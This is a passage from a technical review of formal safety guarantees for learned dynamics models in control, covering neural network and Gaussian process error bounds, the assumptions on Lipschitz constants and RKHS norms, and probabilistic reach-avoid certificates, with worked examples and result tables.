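Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained networks to imitate the equations of a simple vehicle. At each step, their controller solves an optimisation problem to find the best command that is safe according to the network. It avoided collisions in all 100 test runs, but these runs used the network in place of the vehicle, to avoid any mismatch with the original equations. They warn that the same commands may be unsafe for the actual vehicle. Hu and Lan (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, made this kind of calculation 10 to 100 times faster. Their approximation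 is sound because it includes everything the network could predict, but it may not include everything the vehicle could do.

In one test case, Mazouz and colleagues trained a network on simulated data from Husky, a wheeled robot, and used it to train a controller. They then trained another network to imitate the first network and the controller together, and their proof is about this last network. The last network can differ from the combination it imitates, the first network can differ from the simulator, and the simulator can differ from a real Husky. The proven probability of safety accounts for none of these differences.

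*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) presents a method for choosing among several controllers so that a system reaches a goal without hitting an obstacle. The method divides the state space into cells and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of success from each cell. The largest test, with five state variables and networks of five hidden layers, took about 15,000 cells and two hours. The bounds move closer together as the cells get smaller, but smaller cells don't reduce the network's prediction error.

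Mazouz et al. and Adams et al. both add zero-mean random noise to the network's predictions. This covers some unpredictability in the plant, but not systematic error. If the network in the running example always predicts a position 0.1 too far to the left, the real vehicle settles 0.2 to the right of where the model predicts. Zero-mean noise would leave the vehicle's average position unchanged.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) is an exception because it includes the model's error in its stability proof, as the table shows.

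| Work | What it proves or computes | Model error included? | Hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Liu | Safe command at each step | No | No |
| Mazouz and colleagues | Probability of safety | No | No |
| Adams and colleagues | Probability of completing a task | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Stability | Yes, given a limit on the plant's steepness | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Safety for 15 to 80 steps | No | No |
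| Shen and Chou | Reachable sets | No | One demonstration |

In the hardware demonstration, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block while a planner recomputed its path about ten times a second. Shen and Chou describe this evaluation as qualitative, so it gives no failure rate.

### From errors at data points to errors everywhere

Testing a network on recorded data shows its error only at the recorded states and commands. Zhou and colleagues bound the error between those points using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

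Let z be any combination of state and command, and let z′ be the nearest data point, at most a distance r away. The error at z is then at most the sum of three terms:

|f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(z′)| + |f(z′) − f̂(z′)| + |f̂(z′) − f̂(z)|.

The first term is the change in the plant's response between the two points, at most L_plant·r. The second is the measured error at the data point, and the third is the change in the network's prediction, at most L_network·r. Therefore

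error anywhere ≤ largest error on the data + (L_plant + L_network)·r.

The distance r is called the covering radius, because balls of that radius around the data points must cover the whole region.

Suppose the largest error on the data is 0.01, the Lipschitz constants are 3 for the plant and 4 for the network, and the covering radius is 0.02. The model error is then at most 0.01 + 7 × 0.02 = 0.15, and a proof can treat the error as a disturbance of up to that size. For a loop that halves the state at each step, this gives an invariant interval of ±0.3. Using the measured error alone would give ±0.02.

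Zhou and colleagues use the error bound to set how fast a Lyapunov function must decrease. If the function's slope is at most M, a model error of 0.15 can change its rate of decrease by at most 0.15M. They therefore require the function to decrease faster than 0.15M under the learned model everywhere outside a small ball around the resting point, which ensures that it also decreases there under the real dynamics. On three simulated systems, including a pendulum, the stable regions they found were comparable to those computed from the true equations.

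*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) gives a similar bound but adds a term for measurement noise, since the recorded response may be wrong. It also gives each data point its own radius, so the bound doesn't have to combine a large gap in one place with a large measured error in another.

### The cost of covering the space

A smaller covering radius gives a better bound but requires more data. Suppose each of the d state and command variables ranges from 0 to 1, and we measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable. A radius of 0.02 then requires 25 grid points per variable, or 25ᵈ in total.

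| Variables | Data points | Time at 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 244 million | 9 months |
| 16 (a drone with 12 states and 4 commands) | 2 × 10²² | 75 trillion years |

Halving the radius to 0.01 would reduce the bound from 0.15 to 0.08, but it would take four times as much data for two variables and 64 times as much for six. The engineer would also have to place the plant at every grid point. Normal operation never reaches most of these points, and some combinations of state and command may be too dangerous to try.

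Computing reachable sets scales much better with the number of state variables than collecting the data does. Shen and Chou's tool took 0.2 seconds to compute reachable sets for a simulated group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. Covering 72 variables to within a radius of 0.02 would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ data points.

A better network can't eliminate this margin, because the bound contains the plant's own Lipschitz constant. Zhou and colleagues prove that some network can match the plant as closely as desired with a Lipschitz constant barely larger than the plant's. In the example, such a network would lower L_network from 4 to about 3 and the bound from 0.15 to 0.13.

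*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the error f − f̂ directly, instead of adding the constants of the plant and the network. This constant can be much smaller than the sum if the network has learned the plant's slopes well. With a value of 0.5 instead of 7, the bound in the example would be 0.02. The method also keeps the system within a trusted region around the data, where the error stays below a chosen limit, so the data need not cover the whole state space. Its guarantees are probabilistic because it estimates the constant from samples.

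### How steep is the plant?

Engineers can compute an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights, but the plant's constant is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues assume it is known. If the plant's equations are known, a tool can often calculate the constant, but it then applies to those equations and not the hardware.

Underestimating the plant's steepness can make the error bound wrong without any sign of it in the data. In the example, neighbouring grid points are 0.04 apart. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, the plant's response can rise by at most 0.06 between two points that show the same value. If the true constant is 10, it can rise by 0.2. A network that predicts that same value between them would fit both points exactly but could still be wrong by 0.2, more than the supposed bound of 0.15. We can use data to refute an assumed constant but not to confirm it, as with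 the noise bounds in set membership.

Plants that make and break contact are especially difficult. When a robot's foot hits the ground or a gripper touches an object, a tiny change in position can greatly change what happens next, so the plant's Lipschitz constant may be very large or may not exist. Shen and Chou say such contact remains a challenge for their method.

Other models replace the assumption about steepness with a different one. Gaussian processes, the subject of the next section, provide error bars that widen with distance from the data. A later section covers neural simulation gap functions, which bound the difference between a simulator and hardware.

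### Learned world models

A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, often from camera images. Many world models learn to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers and then predict how that list will change. Even with a list of 32 numbers, a covering radius of 0.02 would require more than 10⁴⁴ data points. The Lipschitz constant would also be harder to justify, because physics doesn't limit how quickly those numbers can change.

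*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish a world model's safety. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory or its predictions, then lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model learns from new data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which the error from such a simplification could be measured. A proof about the symbolic model would need to allow for that error, just as a proof about f̂ needs to allow for the difference between f̂ and the plant.

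## What do Gaussian process models guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Like a neural network, a Gaussian process can learn dynamics that nobody has written down as equations, and it also gives an error bar for each prediction. A proof can use these error bars as a disturbance bound, but only after they are multiplied by a large enough factor. That factor depends on a property of the plant that is very hard to determine.

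### One prediction

Engineers often keep the nominal equations and learn only what they leave out. In the running example, this could be f(x), the distance that a sloping road pushes the vehicle sideways in one step from position x. Gaussian process regression starts by treating f as a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

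k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly f tends to vary. Here f has a variance of 1 everywhere before any measurement.

Suppose the engineer measures y at the point x₁, with noise variance λ. The prediction at x then has mean μ and standard deviation σ, where

μ(x) = k(x, x₁)·y/(1 + λ) and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + λ).

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the new point is 0.46 length-scales from x₁, which gives a kernel value of 0.9. If the reading is 0.6, the mean is 0.9 × 0.6/1.01 = 0.53 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.81/1.01) = 0.445. Far from x₁, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. With more measurements, vectors and matrices replace the single numbers.

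The formula for σ does not include the reading y, so σ is 0.445 whether the reading is 0.6 or 6. A plant that behaves nothing like the assumed random function therefore does not widen the error bars by itself.

### From an error bar to a bound

A proof needs a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the recording,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x at once.

If this holds for all x, it holds at every step of every later run, so the risk δ does not build up over time. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss a version of β that an engineer can compute from the data. For λ up to 1, it is

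β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)).

- B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of complexity that the kernel defines.
- R is the noise level. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ is the information gain, ½ ln det(I + K/λ), where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points. It measures how much the data reveal about f.

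With B = 5, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the single measurement above gives γ = 2.31 and β = 8.3. The prediction of 0.53 could then be wrong by up to 3.7, whereas a bound of two standard deviations would be 0.89. An older formula replaces γ with the largest information gain that any recording of the same length could give. It also requires the noise variance in the regression to be set to at least 1, which would raise σ in the example from 0.445 to at least 0.77.

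*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that the more a function varies at high frequencies, the larger its norm. For example, if the kernel value between two points is 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both points can have a norm as low as 1.03, while one that drops from 1 to −1 between them has a norm of at least 4.47.

### Why two standard deviations are not enough

If f were a random draw from the Gaussian process, f(x) would lie within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of 95.4% at any one point. The probability that this holds at all points at once is much lower. One remedy is to widen the interval. For a grid of 10,000 points, 4.6 standard deviations are enough to cover the whole grid with a probability of at least 1 − δ = 95%, and a limit on the slope of f extends the bound to the points in between. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian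 Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) takes this approach and estimates the slope limit from the Gaussian process.

However, this still treats the plant as a random draw, when it is one fixed function that the engineer does not know. The bound with B avoids this problem. As *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes, it holds even if an adversary chooses the function, as long as the function's norm stays within the limit.

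Fiedler and colleagues tested the two-sigma interval on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. They drew 10,000 data sets for each function, and on average the interval failed to contain the whole function in 27% of them. They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best controller setting by experiment, trying only settings it has classified as safe. The table shows the results for one such function.

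| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed with the true norm | 0 |
| Computed with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula therefore protects the system only if B is right.

### Using the bound in a proof

A reachable-set tool maps the current set through the mean prediction, then enlarges the result by β·σ(x) plus any disturbance that varies from step to step. Predictive controllers can plan with the same margin. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe simulated a mass on a spring with a friction-like force known beforehand only to lie within ±7. After 100 measurements, the learned bound let the planner use a much larger part of the allowed state range, with a guarantee at δ = 0.001. They could choose B correctly because they had generated the force themselves.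 *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) also plans with such margins, but Fiedler and colleagues list it among several works that set β to a constant without deriving it.

To prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, we must show that V decreases for every f within the bound. Suppose V = |x| and the model predicts that the vehicle moves from x = 1 to 0.5, with σ = 0.1. With β = 2, the next state is at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, so V decreases, but with β = 8.3 it could be 1.33, and the proof fails.

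*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) checks this condition on a grid, with an extra margin for the states between grid points. Its algorithm also chooses where to collect data. It starts with a controller that is safe in a small region, takes measurements only where the bound shows that the system will stay in that region, and then enlarges the region. The paper proves that with a valid β the whole process is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

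They tested it on a simulated pendulum whose nominal model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region was much larger and the pendulum had never fallen. This did not test the theorem, however, because they found the theoretical β too conservative for efficient learning and set it to 2. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly.

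A third method is to divide the states into cells. Suppose the model predicts that a vehicle whose state is between 0.4 and 0.6 moves to between 0.2 and 0.3, with an error of at most 0.15. The vehicle can then end up anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, so the proof has to allow for every cell that overlaps that range. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses such limits on the error to bound the probability of each move between cells.

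These tests were all in simulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention earlier work that tuned a real quadrotor with a SafeOpt-type method, in which the Gaussian process predicts how well each controller setting performs rather than how the quadrotor moves. That work also fixed β at 2, according to the 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues.

### Tighter bounds for bounded noise

If the noise has a hard limit, an error bound can hold with certainty. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) splits the prediction error into two parts. The first is the error that would remain with perfect measurements, which is at most B·σ(x), and the second is the effect of the noise on the mean. In the example with one measurement and noise of at most 0.1, the first part is at most 5 × 0.445 = 2.22 and the second at most 0.1 × 0.9/1.01 =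 0.09. The total bound of 2.31 is certain and smaller than the 3.7 from the general formula, which holds with 95% probability.

The table shows the average size of the bounds in their simulations, summed over the state variables. The noise was at most 0.1 per variable in the linear system and 0.2 in the car.

| | Linear system, 2 variables | Car, 5 variables | Car, 5 variables, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
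| Actual error of the new model | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| New bound, certain | 0.86 | 10.3 | 1.48 |
| Older bound, certain | 1.45 | 11.7 | 1.54 |
| New bound, 95% | 0.57 | 5.60 | 0.46 |
| Older formula with the largest information gain, 95% | 7.53 | 22.6 | 6.82 |

The new bounds are still about 8 to 25 times the actual error. A deep kernel, which passes the state through a trained neural network before comparing points, predicts much better here. But changing the kernel also changes the norm of f. Reed and colleagues argue that the old value of B should remain valid, but their argument is one of plausibility, not a proof.

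On a simulated pendulum, the bound that holds with certainty certified a 92.3% probability of staying safe for one step, compared with 49.9% for the older bound. Over ten steps, the same calculation guarantees only 23% with the newer bound and nothing with the older one. The 95% bound gave a safety probability of 99.9% over ten steps.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* that the 95% bound in this last result holds for each state separately, not for all states at once. Reed and colleagues use the largest margin within each region, but this does not fix the problem, because different noise patterns can violate the bound at different states. Teutsch and colleagues obtain bounds that hold for all states at once by combining a grid with a limit on how quickly the kernel changes. Their bounds also cover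 several kinds of noise with heavier tails, but still require a known B.

### Where does the norm bound come from?

Fiedler and colleagues made this their main objection in 2024. Data can give only a lower limit on the norm. Two readings of 1 at the points in the earlier example show that the norm is at least 1.03, but it could be larger if f has a sharp peak where nobody has measured. The noise bounds and Lipschitz constants in earlier sections have the same weakness, but an engineer may be able to set them from physical knowledge, such as the steepest slope of a road or the accuracy of a sensor. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns such knowledge into a number for B. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still calls finding a reliable and reasonably tight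 upper limit an open problem. It suggests, among other options, multiplying the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor, but nobody can say how large that factor should be.

Choosing a very large B is also risky in practice, because the bounds may become so wide that an algorithm like SafeOpt cannot find any new setting to try. How much the bounds widen depends on the method. In a test with bounded noise in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), doubling B widened a Gaussian process bound from 1,090 to 2,158. The tightest bound that the same assumptions allow widened only from 20.3 to 24.4, because it uses the data to exclude more of the possible functions. An engineer with bounded noise can therefore choose a generous B when using the tightest bound, but still has to guess how large B must be.

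### What the replies have settled

Valid values of β used to be too large to use, but this part of the problem now has a good answer. In 2021 experiments with 50 measurements, Fiedler and colleagues computed β values between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the bounds contained the true function every time. There is now little reason to fix β at 2 when B is known.

The problem of a wrong kernel is only partly solved. The same study generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length-scale of 0.5, which assumes smoother functions. At δ = 0.01, 6 of 50 functions violated the bound more often than allowed. A corrected bound contained every function, but it needs a limit on the difference between the two kernels, and its average width was 96, compared with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

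Fiedler and colleagues state that the opposite error, a length-scale that is too short, leaves the original bound valid, but this holds only if B is large enough for the new kernel. With one input, a bump shaped like a kernel with length-scale 0.5 has a norm of 1 under that kernel, but about 1.36 under one with length-scale 0.2. With six inputs, the second norm would be about 6.3. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) instead computes a confidence region for settings such as the length-scale and derives a bound that covers every value in that region.

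*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) tries to estimate the norm itself by measuring a function on finer and finer grids. The smallest norm that fits the data rises towards the true norm at a predictable rate, which makes it possible to extrapolate. The paper reports that the estimated upper limit was never too low in tests with known norms, but its results include a limit of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880, so the estimate is not a guarantee. The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, up to 6,561 points for two inputs. It therefore suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow control algorithm that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation, but not an unknown plant with noisy sensors. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm during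 operation and proves safety, but Wenzel and colleagues class it among the methods that assume a random function.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that does not need the norm. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. For safety, it relies on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E, so if the reading at one setting is y, the true value at any setting a distance d away is at least y − E − L·d. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct, whatever the kernel or β. In tests on synthetic functions, LoSBO stayed safe and often found better settings than SafeOpt with a valid β, but there is no proof that it will explore well.

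This replaces an assumption nobody can interpret with one an engineer can at least argue about. The guarantee still rests on an assumption, and estimating L by experiment would mean trying settings before anyone knows they are safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or from a detailed simulation, though using a simulation would again tie the guarantee to a model.

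## What can be proved when disturbances are random?

A worst-case proof needs a limit on the disturbance, and Gaussian noise has none. Suppose that in the running example a = 1, u = −0.5x and w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. An engineer could assume |w| ≤ 0.3, which is three standard deviations, and prove that the vehicle stays within ±0.6. But as with Gaussian sensor noise, the assumption has to hold at every step. The probability that it holds for 100 steps is only 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 0.76, so the proof does not cover the other 24% of runs.

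Almost all of those runs are safe anyway. A vehicle that starts at the centre gets beyond 0.6 in only about 0.002% of 100-step runs, because large disturbances rarely come in a row. The worst-case proof doesn't account for this, since it allows the largest disturbance at every step. Assuming a larger bound doesn't help much. With |w| ≤ 0.5 the assumption nearly always holds, but the proof only guarantees that the vehicle stays within 1.0. Over unlimited time no bound works, because some disturbance will eventually exceed it.

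*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) considers the probability that a system reaches an unsafe state, rather than whether it can.

### The backward recursion

The reach-avoid probability of a state is the probability that the closed loop, starting there, reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe state. For a run of N steps, we can compute it backwards from the end. Let R_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, R_N(x) is 1 in the target set and 0 elsewhere. At every earlier step,

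R_k(x) = 1 in the target set, 0 in the unsafe set, and otherwise the average of R_{k+1}(f(x, π(x), w)) over w.

Summers and Lygeros (2010) developed this reach-avoid version in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*. Abate and colleagues had treated the simpler problem of staying safe for N steps, where the recursion starts from 1 in every safe state. They also let the controller choose the command with the highest probability of staying safe at each step, and applied the method to heating several rooms when only one heater can be on at a time.

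If the controller cancels the whole state, u = −x, the next state is just w. The vehicle then stays within the required 0.3 of the centre at each step with probability 0.9973, wherever it was before. Over a hundred steps, the recursion gives 0.9973^100 ≈ 0.76, which here is the actual probability of safety rather than a loose bound.

For most plants R_k depends on the state, and a computer has to store it on a grid. As in the Hamilton-Jacobi method, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The number of transition probabilities between cells grows even faster. With 100 cells per variable, two variables require up to 100 million probabilities and six require up to 10²⁴. A grid also introduces an error at each step, and these errors can build up over a long run.

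### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can bound the reach-avoid probability without computing it for every state. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a continuous function V with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on all starting states.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on all unsafe states.
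- Outside the target set, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its average value after one step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

Such a function proves that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p. For p = 0.99, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 100. In the proof, a run stops when the system reaches the target or V reaches 100. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε on average at each step, and cannot go below zero, so the average number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε and the run stops with probability 1. Let q be the probability that it stops because V reached 100. The average of V at the stopping time is then at least 100q. It is also at most 1, because V started at 1 or less and fell on average, so q ≤ 0.01. The remaining runs, which have a total probability of at least 0.99, reach the target without entering an unsafe state, because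 V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.

Probability theorists call a sequence that never rises on average a supermartingale. Unlike a Lyapunov function, V may rise in an individual run.

In the running example with u = −0.5x and noise of standard deviation 0.1, suppose the vehicle starts within ±1, the target is |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2. V = x² satisfies the conditions. It is at most 1 at the start and 4 at the lane edge, so the vehicle reaches the target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/4 = 75%. V = x⁸ also falls on average outside the target (from x = 1, its average after one step is about 0.01). It is 256 at the lane edge, which raises the bound to 99.6%.

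This guarantee ends when the vehicle reaches the target. To bound the probability that it leaves its lane within a fixed time, we can let V rise slightly on average at each step. Near the centre, x⁸ rises by at most about 0.000005 per step on average, so the probability of leaving the lane within 100 steps is at most (1 + 0.0005)/256, still about 0.4%. After about 50 million steps the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer informative. Any valid bound must eventually approach 1, because under Gaussian noise the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1.

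### Learning a steep certificate

Žikelić and colleagues represent both V and the controller as neural networks. A learner trains them together, and a verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin for the states in between. If the verifier finds a violation, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. Starting from three barely trained controllers, Žikelić and colleagues could verify none when they kept the controllers fixed, but they verified two, at 96.7% and 80.9%, when the learner could also adjust the controllers.

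High probabilities are hard to certify this way because V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If the two sets are 1 unit apart, V needs a slope of at least 99 for p = 0.99 and 999,999 for p = 0.999999. The verifier's margin grows with the slope, so the grid must be proportionally finer.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent L = ln V instead. L only has to climb from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 and 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The condition on the average becomes

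ln(average of e^L after one step) ≤ L − ε.

In one of their examples, with p = 0.9999, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction. They also calculate tighter limits on how steep the networks can be. The table gives the highest certified probabilities and the logarithmic method's average run times.

| Simulated system | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Logarithmic certificate | Time |
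|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999% | 8 min |
| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99% | 7 min |
| Preliminary test | 4 | – | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 min |

The method made high-probability guarantees much easier to prove, but adding state variables still makes the proofs harder. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) still describes the need for scalable methods as acute.

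The theorem behind these results assumes that the noise has a limit, because the verifier bounds the average by dividing the noise's range into finitely many pieces. An engineer can cut off Gaussian noise at six standard deviations, which it exceeds in only about 0.00002% of 100-step runs. The certificate weights extreme values within that limit by their tiny probabilities, so allowing for them hardly weakens the result, while it would weaken a worst-case proof much more.

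### Cells with intervals of probability

The second approach keeps the backward recursion but makes it sound when nobody knows the noise distribution. It replaces the plant with a finite model, an interval Markov decision process:

1. Divide the state space into cells, with one extra cell for everything outside.
2. For each cell and command, count how many of the sampled disturbances would take the plant into each other cell.
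3. Turn each count into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.
4. Run the recursion backwards, using the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow.

The intervals matter most for rare events. Suppose the controller is again u = −x, the limit is 0.3, and none of 1,000 recorded disturbances exceeds 0.3, which happens in about 7% of such recordings. A model that uses the observed frequency of zero predicts that the system will certainly stay safe. The 95% confidence interval includes probabilities of up to 0.30% per step, so it gives a probability of at least 0.74 of staying safe for 100 steps, compared with a true probability of 0.76.

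*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a simulated drone in turbulence. The plant was linear with known equations and six state variables, and the method divided its states into 25,515 cells. Controllers designed with the observed frequencies succeeded less often in simulation than their models predicted, while those designed with intervals met their guarantees. Computing the intervals and solving the model took one to eight minutes.

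A satellite-docking problem, also with six variables, needed 158,125 cells and 339 million transitions. To have 95% confidence that all the intervals were right, the team could allow each one only about an 8-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The method guaranteed a 56% probability of success, compared with 74% in simulation, under noise that the team had deliberately made strong. The computation took over an hour, and with 20,000 noise samples instead of 3,200, the model no longer fitted into 64 GB of memory. Merging cells with similar chances of success solved the memory problem.

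If the plant's equations are unknown too, the intervals also have to cover the differences between states in the same cell. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only recorded transitions and an upper limit on the plant's Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) makes the model smaller by estimating the probabilities for each state variable separately. With four variables and 30 cells for each, one command applied in one cell can lead to any of 810,000 cells, but 120 intervals, 30 for each variable, describe all these transitions. The results hold with 95% confidence.

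| Simulated system | State variables | Cells | Certified, 1,000 samples | Certified, 25,000 samples | Time to build, 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2,601 | 91.8% | 99.7% | 36 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 49.4% | 90.8% | 97 s |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 9.4% | 90.2% | 9 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 26.8% | 92.2% | 17 min |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 50.2% | 86.8% | 2.3 h |

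The earlier method would have needed 80 GB of memory for the planar robot instead of 3.4 GB. But the separate estimates are valid only if the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. A gust that both pushes a drone sideways and tilts it would violate this assumption.

The table gives sample counts per cell and command. The planar robot has nine commands, so the total for the last row is about 180 billion transitions. Recording them at ten per second would take almost 600 years. Only a simulator can supply that much data, so the certified probability applies to the simulator.

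These methods also design their own controller, which assigns a command to each cell. To verify an existing neural controller, a tool would have to bound the network's output over every cell, which widens the intervals.

### When the deviation is wrong

Suppose the engineer believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, but the true value is 0.12. With u = −x, the limit of 0.3 is then only 2.5 standard deviations away. The vehicle exceeds it in 1.24% of steps instead of 0.27%, and the probability of 100 safe steps falls from 0.76 to 0.29.

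The smaller the failure probability, the more sensitive it is to such an error. With u = −0.5x and a limit of 0.6, the same change raises the probability of failure from about 0.002% to 0.15%, a factor of roughly 70. The error is easy to make, because an estimate of the standard deviation from 50 measurements has a 95% margin of about ±0.02. Checking the tails directly takes far more data, since a Gaussian disturbance exceeds three standard deviations only once in about 370 steps.

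A certificate can remain valid despite the error when its bound is much lower than the true probability. For example, V = x⁸ still falls on average outside the target when the deviation is 0.2, twice the assumed value, so its bound of 99.6% holds for every deviation up to 0.2. Badings, Koops and colleagues leave for future work the question of how robust their certificates are to changes in the dynamics.

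### Guarding against nearby distributions

A distributionally robust proof covers every noise distribution in a chosen set. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) treats the problem as a game in which an adversary picks a distribution from the set at each step, and the controller chooses its command without knowing which. The recursion stays the same, except that it uses the lowest average that any distribution in the set can produce. Interval models already work this way, since their intervals define the set.

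More often, the set contains all distributions within some distance of an assumed one. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its order-2 version uses the root-mean-square distance and equals 0.02 for zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.12. We calculated the effect of several choices of this set for the controller u = −x and the limit of 0.3.

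| What the engineer assumes about the noise | Most frequent violation, per step | 100 safe steps, probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, deviation 0.10 | 0.27% | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, deviation at most 0.12 | 1.24% | 0.29 |
| Within a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 from the first | 6.1% | 0.002 |
| Within a total variation distance of 0.088 from the first | 9.1% | 0.00007 |
| Any shape, mean 0 and deviation 0.10 | 11.1% | 0.000008 |

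The two distances in the table are just large enough to include the Gaussian with standard deviation 0.12, but they also include distributions that shift probability to where it does the most damage. If the engineer knows the noise is Gaussian and only its standard deviation is uncertain, a range for the standard deviation gives a much better result.

When the shape of the disturbance distribution is unknown, *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, partly because it takes into account more than the mean and variance of the assumed distribution. A set based on this distance can also include distributions that some other measures exclude. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, is infinite for any distribution that allows values the assumed one rules out. If the assumed distribution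 consists of 50 recorded gusts, the distributions in a set based on that divergence can differ in how often those gusts occur, but none can include a gust stronger than any recorded.

The designer still has to choose the distance. Given independent samples of the actual noise, statistical theory can supply a radius within which the true distribution lies with high confidence, and *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) uses a radius that shrinks as more samples are collected. But this radius accounts only for the limited number of samples. If the samples come from calm days or from a simulator, collecting more of them does not show how far the noise may differ on a windy day or on hardware.

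### Shifts between simulator and deployment

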